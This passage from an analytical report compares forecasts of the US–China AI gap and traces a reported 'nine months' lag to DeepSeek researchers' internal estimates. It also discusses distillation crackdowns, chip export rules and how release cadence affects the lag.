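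| Chinese models pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index | scaling01, July 2026 | Late 2027 | Artificial Analysis has replaced the index |
| America is 12 to 24 months ahead, or only a few months, depending on policy | Anthropic, May 2026 | 2028 | Washington has tightened chip rules |
| One chance in five that the leading AI company is Chinese | Lin, January 2026 | 2029 to 2031 | No Chinese lab has led yet |
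| China dominates AI | Schmidt, 2017; Western intelligence assessments, 2021 | 2030 to about 2031 | America still leads in models |
| America has no chance against China | Nicolas Chaillan, 2021 | 2036 to 2041 | Too early to judge |

scaling01's forecasts show how much depends on the test. The Artificial Analysis trends had Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027 and China overtaking America late that year. On Epoch's index, with the same models, the two countries' trend lines never cross. scaling01 trusted the second result more. The replacement of the first index means that nobody will be able to grade that forecast properly.

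### Whose estimate the nine months is

In late November 2026, reports appeared that China might soon fall further behind in AI. Ahmed's (2026) analysis for Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, had "up to nine months" in its headline. Readers could mistake this figure for a measurement or an American boast.

Parekh (2026), in the technology investment newsletter *AI*, traced the figure to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. According to his summary, DeepSeek researchers estimated in internal discussions in October that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about three to six months. They thought it could widen to nine months if distillation became completely impossible.

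The nine-month figure is a conditional forecast, and its condition hasn't been met. It also doesn't account for the American rule on renting chips abroad, which came a month after the researchers' discussions. Parekh reports that Chinese researchers had noticed new defences in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including a statistical fingerprint in the text and weaker answers for suspicious accounts.

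DeepSeek's technical report in April made V4 Pro look about two months behind. Six months later its researchers, speaking privately, started their forecast from a gap of three to six months, although K3 had brought China closer in the meantime. That range includes Epoch's September estimate of 5.9 months, while the public figure was well below it. This is some of the better evidence that audience affects these claims, though it rests on a second-hand account of what unnamed people said.

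Nine months would not be unusual. China was almost that far behind at the end of 2025, and much further behind in early 2024.

The gap may have started to grow. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story from mid-September, had a headline about China closing the gap, but it reported that K3 had dropped from third to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking since July as American companies released new models. By then, She Zongming was hearing doubts in China about whether its labs had relied on distillation all along. She Zongming answered these doubts by citing K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot had improved its model after the American labs tightened their defences. This evidence is weaker than it looks because K3.1 Pro is K3 with extra training, and Moonshot had built K3 before the crackdown.

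The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, gives more specific reasons to expect delays. Z.ai had planned to release its roughly three-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 in November. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. According to Parekh, most of Moonshot's Nvidia chips are in foreign data centres, and the company has already dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

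A rough calculation shows what Moonshot's delay would do to the lag. Between Chinese releases the date-matched lag grows by a month every month, so

average lag = lag on release day + half the time between releases.

K3 was 4.4 months behind on release day. If a release like it came every six months, the lag would average 7.4 months. With one a year, it would average 10.4 months and exceed 16 just before each release. Going from two releases a year to one therefore adds three months to the average, which is at the low end of the three to six months that the DeepSeek researchers expected from losing distillation.

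The calculation wrongly assumes that Moonshot alone sets China's pace. DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai could release something better in between. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The model has a quarter of the parameters planned for GLM-5.5, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. Z.ai has an interest in supporting its share price, but independent testers will be able to check the claim.

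American officials can cite the nine-month figure as proof that their crackdown works, and Anthropic can cite it as proof that distillation mattered. Chinese labs can cite it when they ask Beijing for money or for permission to import chips. The people who described DeepSeek's discussions to a reporter may have had one of these aims, even if the researchers did not.
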